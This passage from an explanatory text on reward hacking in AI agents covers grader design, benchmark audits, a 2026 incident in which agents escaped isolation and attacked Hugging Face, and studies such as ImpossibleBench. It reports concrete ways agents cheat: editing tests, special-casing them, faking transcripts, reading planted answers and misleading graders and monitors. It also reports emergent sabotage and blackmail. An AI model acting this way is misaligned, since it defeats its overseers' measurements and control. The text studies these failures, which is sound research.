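| Tools | Their output | Normally not | Yes, through commands | The agent can reach whatever its tools can reach |
| Working files | Yes | Yes | Yes | Nothing stored here can safely decide the score |
| Visible tests | Yes | Often | Yes | The agent can check its work, or write a program that fits only these tests |
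| Hidden tests | It shouldn't | It shouldn't | Only if isolation fails | The agent has to guess any requirement missing from its instructions |
| Grading program | It shouldn't need to | It shouldn't | Through the files it submits | The grader should run on a separate machine |
| Grading model | Not usually | No | Yes, through the text it submits | A persuasive submission can raise the score |
| Human rater | Only what the rater writes | No | Yes, through what the rater sees | The rater has to check the result as well as the agent's account of it |
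| Training update | No | No | Yes, through the actions that earn reward | Training reinforces a rewarded shortcut along with rewarded skill |

Where the table says "it shouldn't", the developer has to enforce that, and a copy of the answer can turn up in an unexpected place. Software projects usually keep a history of every change, so a coding agent's working files may include the fix it is supposed to write. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the ranking company Artificial Analysis dropped one coding test after finding that some models had copied fixes from these histories. Hyrax (2026), a software vendor's blog, reports second-hand that one model's score on the same test fell from 87.1 to 73.0 percent in an experiment where the company Cursor sealed the histories and restricted internet access.

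### What the grader looks at

An agent that can see the tests knows what the developer requires and can check its own work. It can also write a program that recognises the tests and returns the expected answers. If the tests are among its working files, it can edit them too. The developer can easily undo the edits by running a clean copy of the tests after submission, but a program written to fit the tests will still pass.

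Hidden tests make that kind of cheating harder, but they may check for requirements nobody gave the agent, and they stop being hidden once they or their answers get into training data. A reasonable compromise is to state every name and format the tests depend on and hide only the inputs, though someone then has to write that description carefully for each task.

The developer also has to decide whether to grade only the finished files or also the *transcript*, the record of what the agent wrote and what its commands returned. Grading only the files takes little work and follows Russell and Norvig's advice to score results instead of conduct. But an agent can produce the same files by solving the problem or by copying someone else's solution, and a developer who wants to measure ability needs to know which it did.

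A transcript can reveal the difference, but it may be very long and take time or computation to read. It also becomes part of the reward process, which gives the agent a reason to make it look good, so the developer has to keep the record where the agent can't alter it. Training against a transcript monitor can also teach the agent to evade the monitor, as happened with Uesato and colleagues' tampering detector.

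### A program, a model or a person

Grading with a program is the cheapest option, and a program can apply exactly the same standard to a million attempts. But it checks only what its author thought of, so the main cost is writing and maintaining good tests.

A grading model can judge qualities that are hard to program, such as whether an explanation is clear. Each judgement takes computation and may be wrong. The agent could also influence the grading model through the text it writes. In its technical report on a July 2026 security incident, OpenAI lists persuading a grading model as one form of reward hacking.

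Human raters can notice problems nobody anticipated, but they are slow and expensive, and they get tired. Many developers will therefore want a program to grade every attempt and people to examine a sample. The sample should include some of the highest-scoring attempts, because an attempt that cheats successfully will get a high score.

### The rater is in the environment

When a human rater's ratings are used as reward, the rater is part of the agent's environment, even though a rater seems to stand outside both agent and environment, like Russell and Norvig's observer. The agent can't set the rating at will, but it can influence the rating by changing what the rater believes.

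Suppose a coding agent has failed to fix a bug. If it admits this, the user approves of the answer 30 percent of the time. If it falsely claims success, the user approves 90 percent of the time without running the code and never after running it. If c is the probability that the user runs the code, lying earns more approval when

0.9(1 − c) > 0.3

which is true whenever c is below two-thirds. A developer might conclude that honesty is safe as long as most users check.

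That conclusion fails if the agent can tell users apart. Suppose 98 percent of users always run the code and 2 percent never do. Lying to everyone would win approval only 1.8 percent of the time, but lying only to the users who never run the code would raise approval from the honest agent's 30 percent to 31.2 percent. Training on approval would favour this selective lying, and a reviewer reading a random sample of conversations would find the agent honest in about 98 percent of them.

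In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams and colleagues trained language models on feedback from simulated users, and the models reliably learned to manipulate and deceive. Even when only 2 percent of the users were vulnerable, the models learned to identify and manipulate them while behaving properly with the rest. Adding safety training, or using another model to filter out bad answers, helped in some settings but led to subtler manipulation in others. Because the users were simulated, the experiments don't establish how often such manipulation would work on real users.

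In OpenAI's July 2026 incident, agents went to great lengths to mislead a grader, but Greenblatt (2026), one of the outside investigators, reports that they only rarely seemed to want to deceive humans. One of the worst cases he and his colleagues found was a malicious software change with a misleading description. These findings are compatible with the 2024 results, because the models in those experiments got their reward from users, while the 2026 agents believed that an automated scorer would grade them.

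### A protected measure can be wrong

SWE-bench Verified, a widely used coding benchmark, consists of 500 problems from public software projects. The model receives a description of each problem and the code from before the fix, but has no access to the tests. It passes only if its changes satisfy all of them. Some tests check that the problem is fixed, and the others check that nothing else has broken.

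OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified in 2024 by having three experts independently review each of 1,699 problems from an older benchmark. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) describes what OpenAI found when it checked the benchmark again. OpenAI chose the 138 problems that its model o3 hadn't consistently solved in 64 attempts, and at least six experienced engineers reviewed each one. Another team verified any fault they reported.

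The reviewers found serious faults in 59.4 percent of these problems:

- 35.5 percent had tests that were too narrow and rejected correct solutions over details of how the programmer wrote them. In one, the tests looked for a function called `get_annotation`, a name that appeared nowhere in the description.
- 18.8 percent had tests that were too wide and checked for things the description didn't ask for. One description covered a single fault in a mathematical function, but the tests covered three.
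- 5.1 percent had other faults.

This comes to about 82 problems, or 16.4 percent of the benchmark. A model that failed all 82 and solved everything else would score 83.6 percent. The best models had reached 80.9 percent, so there was little room to measure real improvement. The rate for the whole benchmark can't be inferred from the audit, because OpenAI picked problems that o3 found hard.

Some of the answers had also leaked into the models' training data. All the models OpenAI examined, from three companies, could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description for some problems. OpenAI's own GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that the company considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a setting that the description didn't explicitly ask for, and the model's written reasoning shows that it remembered the setting from the project's release notes. The agent couldn't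 access the tests while it worked, but its weights already contained some of what it needed to pass them.

OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, and later audited it in July 2026. The best score on its 731 public problems had risen from 23.3 to 80.3 percent in eight months. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automated filter flagged 286 problems as possibly broken. AI agents then investigated each one several times, running tests and inspecting the code, and a researcher made the final decision. This process found 200 broken problems. Separately, five engineers reviewed every flagged problem and found 249 broken.

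OpenAI estimates that about 30 percent of SWE-Bench Pro is broken and no longer recommends it. An independent audit of all the problems, described in *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, found 15 to 24 percent unsolvable. The audit counted a narrower set of faults, so the two results don't necessarily conflict.

If 30 percent of the problems are broken, a model scoring 80.3 percent must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. Some broken problems are easy to pass because their tests check too little and accept an incomplete fix. The engineers chose this as the most common fault in 9.4 percent of the benchmark's problems, while the AI-assisted review put the figure at 4.1 percent. An AI reviewer that misses such cases leaves in place tests that an agent can pass without fully fixing the problem.

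These faults are errors in the performance measure. They can occur without the agent tampering with anything, and better isolation would not have fixed them. OpenAI now favours tests that experts write privately and trained reviewers grade, though it acknowledges that this takes a lot of resources.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI used ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks, to test its models' ability to attack software. In each task, an agent must exploit a particular weakness in a program to retrieve a *flag*, a piece of data that proves it succeeded. To measure the models' full ability, OpenAI switched off the safeguards it uses in its products and relied on isolation to contain the models. The isolation failed, and agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data.

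OpenAI published its findings on 26 August. On the same day, the research organisation METR published *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by two of its staff and a colleague from Redwood Research, another research group. The investigation concentrates on the agents' behaviour from 7 to 13 July. OpenAI's documents also cover the earlier and later events.

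| What OpenAI meant to keep out of reach | What happened |
|---|---|
| The internet | Agents got access through an internal service that supplied software packages |
| Other agents | About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through the same service |
| Control of OpenAI's own systems | Agents gained administrator access to the package service and later to a research cluster |
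| Other companies' systems | About 700 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face |
| A way to get the flag without the break-in | Agents worked out how to generate the flags within hours |
| The scorer | METR saw no general method of fooling it succeed by 13 July |

OpenAI had given the agents access to the package service because they needed it to install software. But the service could reach the internet, and it kept files that other agents could see. OpenAI had based the boundary on what the agents could contact directly, without including what their tools could contact for them.

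The message boards began in training in May. According to OpenAI, agents sometimes left notes in shared systems as memory, and other agents found the notes and inferred that they were not alone. Martin's finding that agents can use their surroundings as memory suggests that this could happen without anyone planning it.

People also missed chances to stop it. An internal team noticed message-board activity and forbidden internet access in late May. A monitoring tool raised an alarm on 27 June, but the staff on call advised that the test didn't need to stop. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as warning signs that the company missed or failed to act on.

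### What the agents wanted

METR concludes that the agents seemed to attack Hugging Face mainly to understand how the scorer worked, rather than to steal answers. Many agents believed their tasks were impossible. They could already generate the right flag, but a published paper on ExploitGym had led them to think the scorer would also read their transcripts and reject a flag obtained the wrong way. They hoped that records of other ExploitGym runs on Hugging Face would show how this check worked.

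OpenAI's scorer made no such check. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that all this effort did not raise the agents' scores, and that many had held the correct flag for days. OpenAI still calls the search for solutions online a primary driver of the incident. METR's explanation fits the later stages better, since an agent that already has the answer has little reason to steal it. Greenblatt's summary also supports METR's explanation, reporting that agents most often said they joined the attack to learn how to trick or tamper with the scorer.

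METR's evidence has limits. It had about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' written reasoning. These were so long that METR relied heavily on AI agents to analyse them, and it says those agents are often unreliable. Its investigators spent six days at OpenAI and couldn't question the model mainly responsible.

The agents also tried to falsify their transcripts. METR found at least 96 transcripts in which the recorded output of a command was fake, though all the cases it saw were small tests. OpenAI reports that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. These statements are hard to reconcile unless METR and OpenAI are describing different records.

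An agent acts on what it believes about its scorer, so believing in a check that doesn't exist can give it a reason to tamper. Telling the agents how the scorer worked would have removed their reason to investigate it, but they could then have submitted the flags immediately and got full marks for tasks they hadn't done. OpenAI needed a scorer that could distinguish a real break-in from a generated flag, with a record the agents couldn't falsify.

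The tasks made things worse because 198 of them had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and these made up 93 percent of the tasks discussed on the message board. An agent could not score honestly on an impossible task, so it had no score to lose by cheating, unlike the cleaner, which could earn most of its reward honestly.

Training had also rewarded similar behaviour. One agent had to recreate a software library that it could test but not inspect. It gained access to the original, copied it into its submission and received a positive reward, so the training algorithm made such actions more likely. OpenAI says this kind of probing increased during a training run that contributed to the main model in the incident. The model could therefore show these habits during the ExploitGym test even if no score from that test changed its weights.

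### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI is moving risky workloads into more isolated virtual machines, with separate network controls around each machine and around the cluster that contains them. It is also isolating, restricting or replacing the shared services that agents can still reach. These changes are meant to ensure that a single broken control is no longer enough to let an agent escape.

OpenAI now requires automated monitoring of the written reasoning of models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol whenever they use tools in reinforcement learning or tests. For the most serious alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert was false. OpenAI says that its current monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face.

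OpenAI is also changing what it rewards. More of its graders will assess how an agent completed a task as well as whether it did, and will give credit for recognising a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping safely. This lets an agent earn credit honestly when a task is impossible. But the grader must be able to distinguish impossible tasks from hard ones, or an agent could get credit for giving up on a hard one. METR's investigation didn't cover OpenAI's planned fixes, so the claims about them are the company's own.

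### Rewards grounded in consequences

Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, object to rewards based on *human prejudgement*, in which a person rates an action without seeing its results. They prefer *grounded* rewards, which measure the action's effects. A grounded reward can still come from a person, such as someone who eats a cake and reports whether it was tasty. An expert who rates only the recipe is prejudging it.

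For a coding agent, a reviewer's opinion of a change would be a prejudgement, and the number of crashes in the week after the change is released would be a grounded measure. Crash counts could expose an error that every test missed. But they would take a week to collect, and other changes to the software would affect them.

Silver and Sutton mainly argue that prejudgement limits what an agent can learn, because the agent can't discover a strategy that its raters fail to appreciate. MONA has the same limit, as a tradeoff for discouraging tampering that takes several steps. A reward based on consequences lets the agent learn plans that nobody understands, whether good or bad.

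Silver and Sutton suggest keeping such an agent useful with a reward function that adapts to the user. A neural network would take in the agent's interactions with the user and the world and output the reward as a number. If the user asked to get fitter, the network might combine heart rate, sleep and steps taken. The user would also report how satisfied they were, and this feedback would correct the network's choice of measurements. This resembles Sorg and colleagues' internal rewards, with the user's satisfaction as the outside measure.

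Grounding a reward in those measurements brings it closer to the result the designer wants, but each measurement has its own reward process, and the sensors still need protecting. A step counter attached to a dog, for example, will record steps the user didn't take. The user may notice and complain, but the protection then depends on a human rater again, and the agent may be able to influence what the user notices.

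In *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes accepts that powerful future systems will be reinforcement-learning agents. But he strongly rejects the suggestion that researchers already know, even in outline, how to make them obey people or care about human welfare. In *Foom & Doom 2*, he argues that failures that now look manageable will return in such systems because their reward functions will be written in code instead of natural language. Silver and Sutton's network could partly answer this objection by taking a user's words as input, but it would then be a grading model that the agent might learn to mislead.

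In the discussion of his post, Byrnes adds that it makes little difference whether an agent explicitly pursues reward or has learned to like behaviour that earned it. He assumes that the agent keeps learning throughout its life, as Silver and Sutton propose. If so, Turner's argument is less reassuring, because an agent that never tampered in its early training could still stumble on a way to do so years later and learn to repeat it.

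One reader suggested that developers may have to solve reward hacking anyway before they can build extremely capable systems. Another replied that fixes can work in every case developers test and still fail in extreme ones. Byrnes was fairly optimistic about the models of the time and expected companies to correct the dishonesty of OpenAI's o3 very soon, without new ideas. He was worried about future systems in which reinforcement learning plays a much larger part. In an August 2026 technical report, OpenAI described reward hacking as present in all current frontier language models, so even the part of the problem Byrnes thought easy has lasted longer than he expected.

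## Testing whether an agent earns its score as intended

A score doesn't show whether an agent did the task or found a way round it, so an evaluator needs other evidence. There are four main ways to get it:

| Test | How it works | What it can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second measure | The evaluator also scores the result in a way the agent never sees | Whether the success extends beyond the visible score | Why it doesn't |
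| Transcript review | A person or a model reads the record of the agent's work | How the agent got its result | Anything the reader misses or the record omits |
| Task with no honest solution | The tests contradict the instructions | Whether the agent breaks its instructions to pass | How often it would do so if it could pass honestly |
| Planted shortcut | The evaluator leaves an answer within reach and records whether the agent uses it | How often the agent takes that shortcut | Whether it takes any others |

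### A measure the agent never sees

Suppose an agent attempts 100 programming tasks. For each task, it can run one set of tests, and the evaluator keeps a second set hidden. Its programs pass the visible tests on 80 tasks. Of those 80 programs, 62 also pass the hidden tests and 18 do not.

An evaluator might report this as 18 cases of reward hacking, since the agent may have written programs to fit the visible tests. But there are other possible explanations:

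- The agent made an honest mistake in a case that the visible tests don't cover.
- The instructions were ambiguous, and the hidden tests reject a reasonable reading of them.
- The hidden tests are faulty or check for something nobody asked for.
- The hidden tests ran under different conditions, such as a shorter time limit.

The agent may also have cheated on some of the 62 programs that passed both sets, because a copied solution can pass every test. Suppose reviewers examine all 80 programs. Of the 18 that failed the hidden tests, they find that 5 detect the visible tests, 9 contain ordinary bugs and 4 are correct but failed because the hidden tests were faulty. Of the 62, they find that the agent copied 6 from a published fix. The agent therefore cheated on 11 tasks (5 + 6) and honestly solved 60 (62 − 6 + 4), whereas the test results alone would suggest 18 and 62.

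*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) uses this kind of gap to measure reward hacking on 30 tasks, ranging from a program that reads a common data format to an entire operating-system kernel. The visible tests check each feature separately, and the hidden tests combine features as a real user would. Every frontier agent did about as well as possible on the visible tests but scored lower on the hidden ones, and the gap was larger for smaller models.

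This pattern is consistent with reward hacking, but also with a lack of skill. Getting features to work together is harder than getting each one to work alone, and smaller models are generally worse programmers. A developer deciding how to retrain the model cares which explanation is right, though someone who wants to use the software may not.

### Reading the transcripts

METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes how OpenAI's model o3 cheated on programming and AI research tasks. In one task, o3 had to write a fast program to run on a graphics processor. Its program found the correct answer, already calculated, in the scorer's data and returned it. The program also disabled a step needed for accurate timing, so it appeared to finish almost instantly. In another task, o3 replaced the evaluation function with one that always reported success.

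To find these cases, METR staff inspected unusually high scores on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, then read every run on the tasks where they had found cheating. Looking for unusually high scores doesn't work on HCAST, another set of tasks, because its scores can't go above 1. There, a language model flagged suspicious runs and people reviewed them.

METR found reward hacking in 0.7 percent of o3's HCAST runs. It was more than 43 times as common on RE-Bench, where o3 cheated in every run of one task. METR suggests the higher rate may be because RE-Bench shows the model the entire scoring function, which makes cheating easier and may give it the idea. The RE-Bench tasks may also be harder.

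These rates are probably too low, because both methods miss cases. When METR tried them on the same RE-Bench runs of an older Claude model, the monitoring model found four cases and the search for high scores found three, but together they found five.

The transcripts also give mixed evidence about whether o3 misunderstood its task. After o3 planned one of these cheats, METR asked it ten times whether the plan followed the user's intention, and it answered "no" every time. On some other tasks, it reliably answered that its cheating was what the user wanted. METR points out that its tests don't give the model any reward, so cheating on them is evidence of habits learned in training. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Apollo Research later found that o3 favoured the grader over human instructions when the two conflicted, and did so more as training progressed.

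*BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026) cites similar behaviour in chess experiments by Bondarenko and colleagues (2025), in which models replaced the chess engine with a dummy program. The result looks like a win, but beating a dummy program is not evidence of skill at chess.

In the largest recent review, *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents*, Luo, Luu and colleagues (2026) examined 3,810 passing attempts on five benchmarks and separated cheating from other undeserved passes. One language model judged each attempt, a second challenged the verdict, and another settled disagreements. The researchers called a pass *unearned* if the agent hadn't shown the ability the task was meant to test. They counted an unearned pass as reward hacking only if there was also evidence that the agent had knowingly used a way around the task and that this affected the grade or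 was meant to.

One agent passed a task it should have failed. It wrote all seven tests it was asked for but put them in a new file instead of the required one. Nothing suggested that the agent was exploiting the grader, so counting this as reward hacking would lead the developer to fix the wrong problem.

On SWE-bench Pro, Luo and colleagues compared models from the same company on tasks they had passed. They counted a task if any of the model's passing attempts on it involved reward hacking:

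| Model | Tasks passed | Tasks with reward hacking |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 49 | 24% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 49 | 73% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 36 | 11% |
| GPT-5.1 | 104 | 2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 104 | 68% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96 | 0% |

Most of the fall in the newest models came from fewer cases of copying the answer from a project's history. But Luo and colleagues don't attribute this to better alignment, because they hadn't given every model the same access to project histories and the internet, and some models may have copied less only because they couldn't reach the answer.

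The table also leaves out tasks that the models failed. A model that stops cheating may fail a task it would otherwise have passed, which removes the task from its total. This explains only a small part of the fall between Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, because Fable 5's rate was still 67 percent on the 36 tasks that Fable 5.1 passed.

The judges' accuracy is less certain. Two of the researchers independently labelled 39 attempts and agreed on 31. The judges matched all 31 labels, but the attempts the researchers agreed on are presumably the clearest cases.

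Reviewing only passing runs also misses failed attempts to cheat. Gui (2026), in *Coding or Cheating?*, gave models difficult tasks in an environment that contained no copy of the answer and had no internet access. Nearly every model still looked for one, in the project's history or elsewhere on the machine. Gui thinks the models learned this shortcut from training environments that did leak answers. The experiment didn't include Fable 5.1 or Astra, so it doesn't contradict their low rates. Some of the commands Gui counts, such as listing installed packages, also have legitimate uses, so whether they are attempts to cheat depends on why the model ran them.

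### Tasks with no honest solution

An evaluator who knows that every pass breaks the rules doesn't need to judge intent from a transcript. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) makes this possible by changing the tests in existing coding benchmarks to contradict the instructions. For example, the instructions might ask for a function that identifies prime numbers, while one test passes only if the function reports that 7 isn't prime. In the *one-off* version of a task, one expected answer is wrong, and in the *conflicting* version, the tests require two incompatible results.

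They made both versions of 103 short programming problems and 349 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. To check the SWE-bench tasks, they ran the new tests on the original solution and on the unchanged code, and discarded any task where either one passed. The agent could read and edit the tests, but was instructed not to edit them and to stop if they were flawed.

GPT-5 still passed 76 percent of the one-off tasks from SWE-bench and 54 percent of the conflicting ones. It passed only 2.9 percent of the short one-off problems. The models found several ways to pass:

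- editing the tests;
- recognising a test and returning the answer it expected;
- counting how many times a test had called a function and changing the answer on a later call;
- creating an object that counted as equal to any text it was compared with.

On the conflicting tasks, Claude models mostly edited the tests, while OpenAI's models used a wider range of methods. Making the tests read-only therefore helped more with Claude Opus 4.1 than it would with a model that mostly uses other methods. Hiding the tests reduced passes on the conflicting tasks to nearly zero, but the models also did worse on the original, solvable tasks.

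A high pass rate on impossible tasks doesn't mean that an agent cheats as often in normal work, because on these tasks, as on the unsolved ExploitGym tasks, it has no honest score to lose. A pass also doesn't prove that the agent intended to cheat. Zhong and colleagues think that most of the few passes with hidden tests came from programs written to accommodate unexpected requirements.

Because every pass is known to break the rules, these tasks can also test how well a model detects cheating in a transcript. Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4 caught 86 to 89 percent of the cheating on the short problems, but only 42 to 65 percent on the SWE-bench tasks. In one case, the agent had to stop a program from using outdated setting names, but a test required the program to prefer an outdated name. The agent satisfied the test and explained the change as "backward compatibility", and the monitor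 accepted this. If a monitor's verdict is used to calculate the reward, the monitor becomes part of the performance measure and can lose its value.

### Planted shortcuts

More ordinarily, an agent has both an honest way to succeed and a shortcut. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Roth, Bercovich and Efroni, 2026) added a folder called "admin", containing the solution and the grader's tests, to 89 tasks that agents perform through a computer's command line. Software recorded any access to these files, so nobody had to judge whether the agent had opened them.

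With no extra instructions, Kimi K3 opened the files in 23 percent of its runs, Claude Opus 5 in 31 percent, GPT-5.6 Sol in 34 percent, GLM-5.2 in 45 percent and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 48 percent. Roth and colleagues call these rates lower bounds, because an agent could have cheated without opening the files.

Not every recorded access is clearly cheating. The notice in the folder explains what the files are for, but the version printed in the paper doesn't forbid reading them. In one run, Claude Opus 5 read the grader's tests, said so in its final report and offered to redo the task without them. A user could reasonably object to using this result as a measure of ability, but the agent didn't conceal anything. The rates with explicit instructions are therefore better evidence of misconduct.

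*BaitBench* plants its shortcuts in data and adds a second measure. In one task, an agent must predict a number for each row of a table. Each row belongs to an entity, such as a customer, and part of the number is an amount specific to that entity. The same entities appear in the training data and the public test, so the agent can look up this amount instead of predicting it. The hidden test contains only new entities, so the agent can't look up the amount there.

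Prasad and colleagues ran seven agents on this task and two others. Language-model judges classified 57.1 percent of the runs as reward hacking, with averages ranging from 20.8 percent for Kimi K2.5 to 76.1 percent for Claude Opus 4.6. Kimi's average was low partly because it often did little work. More than half of its runs contained no logged experiments, and its rate among the rest was 46.8 percent.

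In the two tasks that asked for a number, the typical difference between public and hidden error was 1.005 in runs labelled as reward hacking and 0.012 in the others. This doesn't independently confirm the labels, because the judges had seen the hidden scores. Calling the lookup cheating assumes that future data will contain new entities. A shop predicting how much its existing customers will spend might want the agent to look up their past spending.

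In another task, every label came from a simulated coin toss, so no honest method could do better than chance. The rate there was only 16.3 percent. Agents often read the test answers while choosing a method, but the judges didn't count this if the final program didn't use the leak and scored near chance on the hidden test.

Roth and colleagues also tested four of their five models, all except Gemini, on two other reward-hacking benchmarks. The four cheated on 78 to 100 percent of the tasks in ImpossibleBench but on at most 2 percent of those in EvilGenie. GLM-5.2 cheated most often of the four on the tasks with an admin folder and least often on ImpossibleBench. A developer therefore can't take a low rate on one test as evidence that an agent will rarely cheat on another.

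The effect of difficulty on cheating depends on the test. Roth and colleagues found more cheating on harder tasks, while Zhong and colleagues found more on impossible versions of easier tasks. One likely reason is that opening a folder to cheat takes the same effort however hard the task is, while cheating on an impossible task often requires understanding the code first.

### Telling the agent not to cheat

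Several of these experiments repeated the same tasks with clearer instructions:

| Test | Agent | Original rate | Added or changed instruction | New rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One METR task | o3 | 80% | Don't cheat | 80% |
| The same task | o3 | 80% | Use only methods the designer likely intended | 95% |
| BaitBench | Average of seven | 60% | Avoid leakage and other invalid shortcuts | 54% |
| Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench | GPT-5.6 Sol | 34% | Avoid any hacking vulnerability | 16% |
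| The same benchmark | GPT-5.6 Sol | 34% | Don't open files with solutions or tests | 0% |
| ImpossibleBench, short conflicting problems | GPT-5 | 92% | Stop and explain if the tests are flawed | 1% |

METR ran each version only 20 times, so the rise from 80 to 95 percent is a difference of three runs and may be chance. The result still shows that a general instruction can have little effect. The large reductions came from instructions that described the situation precisely, which a developer can write only if they already know about the shortcut. For this reason, Roth and colleagues consider the general warning the most realistic condition.

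The effect of an instruction also varies by model. The general warning raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's rate from 48 to 60 percent but roughly halved the rates of the other four models. When told not to read the contents of the admin folder, Gemini still accessed the planted files in 16 percent of runs. In one run with the same instruction, GLM-5.2 executed the scripts in the folder, reasoning that the ban covered only reading them.

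Giving a stuck agent an acceptable alternative to cheating can work better than a warning alone. On the conflicting SWE-bench tasks, Zhong and colleagues let agents end the task by asking for human intervention. This reduced GPT-5's cheating rate from 54 to 9 percent and o3's from 49 to 12 percent, but had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1. Performance on the original tasks fell relatively little.

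### One model with three time horizons

An evaluator that finds cheating has to decide how to score it. That decision made a very large difference when METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol before its release.

METR measures a model's *50 percent time horizon*, the length of task that the model can complete half the time. Task length is the time the task takes a skilled person, not how long the model runs. A model with a two-hour time horizon succeeds about half the time on tasks that take people two hours, and generally does better on shorter tasks and worse on longer ones.

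Suppose a model attempts ten tasks that each take a person 20 hours. It solves three honestly, cheats on four and fails three. If cheating counts as failure, its success rate is 30 percent, so its time horizon is probably below 20 hours. If the evaluator discards the four cheating attempts, the rate is three out of six, or 50 percent, which suggests a time horizon of 20 hours. If cheating counts as success, the rate is 70 percent and the time horizon is longer than 20 hours.

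For GPT-5.6 Sol, the three rules gave these results:

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The first rule, which METR normally uses, can underestimate a model that cheats on tasks it could have solved honestly. The last rule gives the model credit for abilities it hasn't shown. Discarding the attempts left no data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative, and the upper end of the resulting interval is more than five years of full-time work.

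According to The Decoder, only five of the 228 tasks in METR's collection take people 16 hours or more, so a few attempts can have a large effect on a high estimate. METR doesn't consider any of the three figures robust. It believes, based partly on other benchmark results from OpenAI, the model isn't far ahead of its competitors at software and research.

GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest detected cheating rate of any public model METR had tested with the same agent software. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In another, it put exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests. METR notes that task and prompt wording can also affect how often a model cheats.

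METR found it reassuring that OpenAI had detected and reported such obvious misbehaviour, but said it could become more worried if future models showed much less misbehaviour, because they might have learned to avoid detection. GPT-6 Astra's rate of 0 percent on SWE-bench Pro could reflect better behaviour, less access to answers or better concealment. Running both models with identical access would test whether access explains the result. Distinguishing better behaviour from better concealment would require evidence from inside the training process, which METR says an ordinary test before release can't provide.

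### From reward hacking to other misconduct

A model that cheats on a coding test may do little harm if the only consequence is a bad program. Researchers are more concerned that learning to cheat could change how the model behaves elsewhere.

Denison and colleagues reported an early result of this kind in 2024. According to *ImpossibleBench*, they found that language models trained in simple environments with obvious loopholes went on to use different loopholes in more complex environments. Sometimes the models went from gaming the measure to tampering with it, changing their own reward function and training code and avoiding detection.

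This kind of transfer varies between models. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes training models on some exploits and testing them on others. Qwen models became significantly more likely to use the unfamiliar exploits only when someone explicitly asked them to cheat. OpenAI's GPT-OSS models did so whether or not anyone asked.

In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported on models they had trained in coding environments that came from Anthropic's production training and were vulnerable to reward hacking. According to *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026), the models that learned to cheat also sabotaged safety research, reasoned about harmful goals and pretended to be aligned. Rogero adds that training on human feedback removed the misbehaviour from casual conversations but not from more complex tasks.

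The most reliable remedy, called *inoculation prompting*, was to change the instructions during training to describe reward hacking as acceptable. The models still learned to cheat, but they didn't develop the other misconduct. One possible explanation is that rewarding a model for doing something it believes is forbidden reinforces disobedience as well as the particular trick. If the instructions allow the trick, the model can learn it without learning to disobey. Researchers still don't fully understand why the method works, and Rogero reports that later work has found gaps in its protection.

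Jose and Stastny independently reproduced both results with Llama 3.3, an openly available model with 70 billion parameters. They trained it on 103 coding problems whose tests were wrong, and included hints about ways to cheat. They then tested its behaviour in simulated situations unrelated to coding. In one, the model could use blackmail to stop its developers from installing a system that would detect misalignment. In another, it could frame a colleague for breaking financial rules to expand its own role.

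Models that learned to cheat behaved worse in these tests, while models trained in a version of the environment without loopholes didn't. Models that cheated under inoculation prompts scored about as well as those that had never learned to cheat. Each average combined five training runs, but all of the runs used the same base model.

Other attempts have found weaker effects. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) repeated the experiment at the UK AI Security Institute with openly available models. They found no measurable benefit from inoculation prompting, but acknowledge that this result is hard to interpret because misalignment was rare and the error bars were wide. If a model rarely misbehaves after learning to cheat, the prompts have little misbehaviour to prevent.

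*Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* disputes how general the effect is. It points out that Anthropic had also trained its models on *synthetic documents*, texts written to teach a model particular facts or beliefs. These documents could have contributed to the result, but they can't fully explain it, because Jose and Stastny found wider misconduct without them. The evidence suggests that learning to cheat can lead to other misconduct, but not that it always does.

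Jose and Stastny also tried synthetic documents as a remedy. Before the reinforcement learning, they trained models on about 56,000 documents that presented reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find faults. The models then described reward hacking favourably, defended this view when challenged and approved of examples of their own cheating. But after they learned to cheat, they misbehaved more than models that had never seen the documents. A developer who had only asked the models what they thought of reward hacking would have expected them to misbehave less.

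## What changes when the agent is part of its environment

The frameworks described so far treat the agent and its environment as separate things that exchange only actions, observations and perhaps rewards. A real vacuum cleaner breaks this assumption, because its program runs on a circuit board in the room it cleans. If the board gets wet, the water can change which action the program selects.

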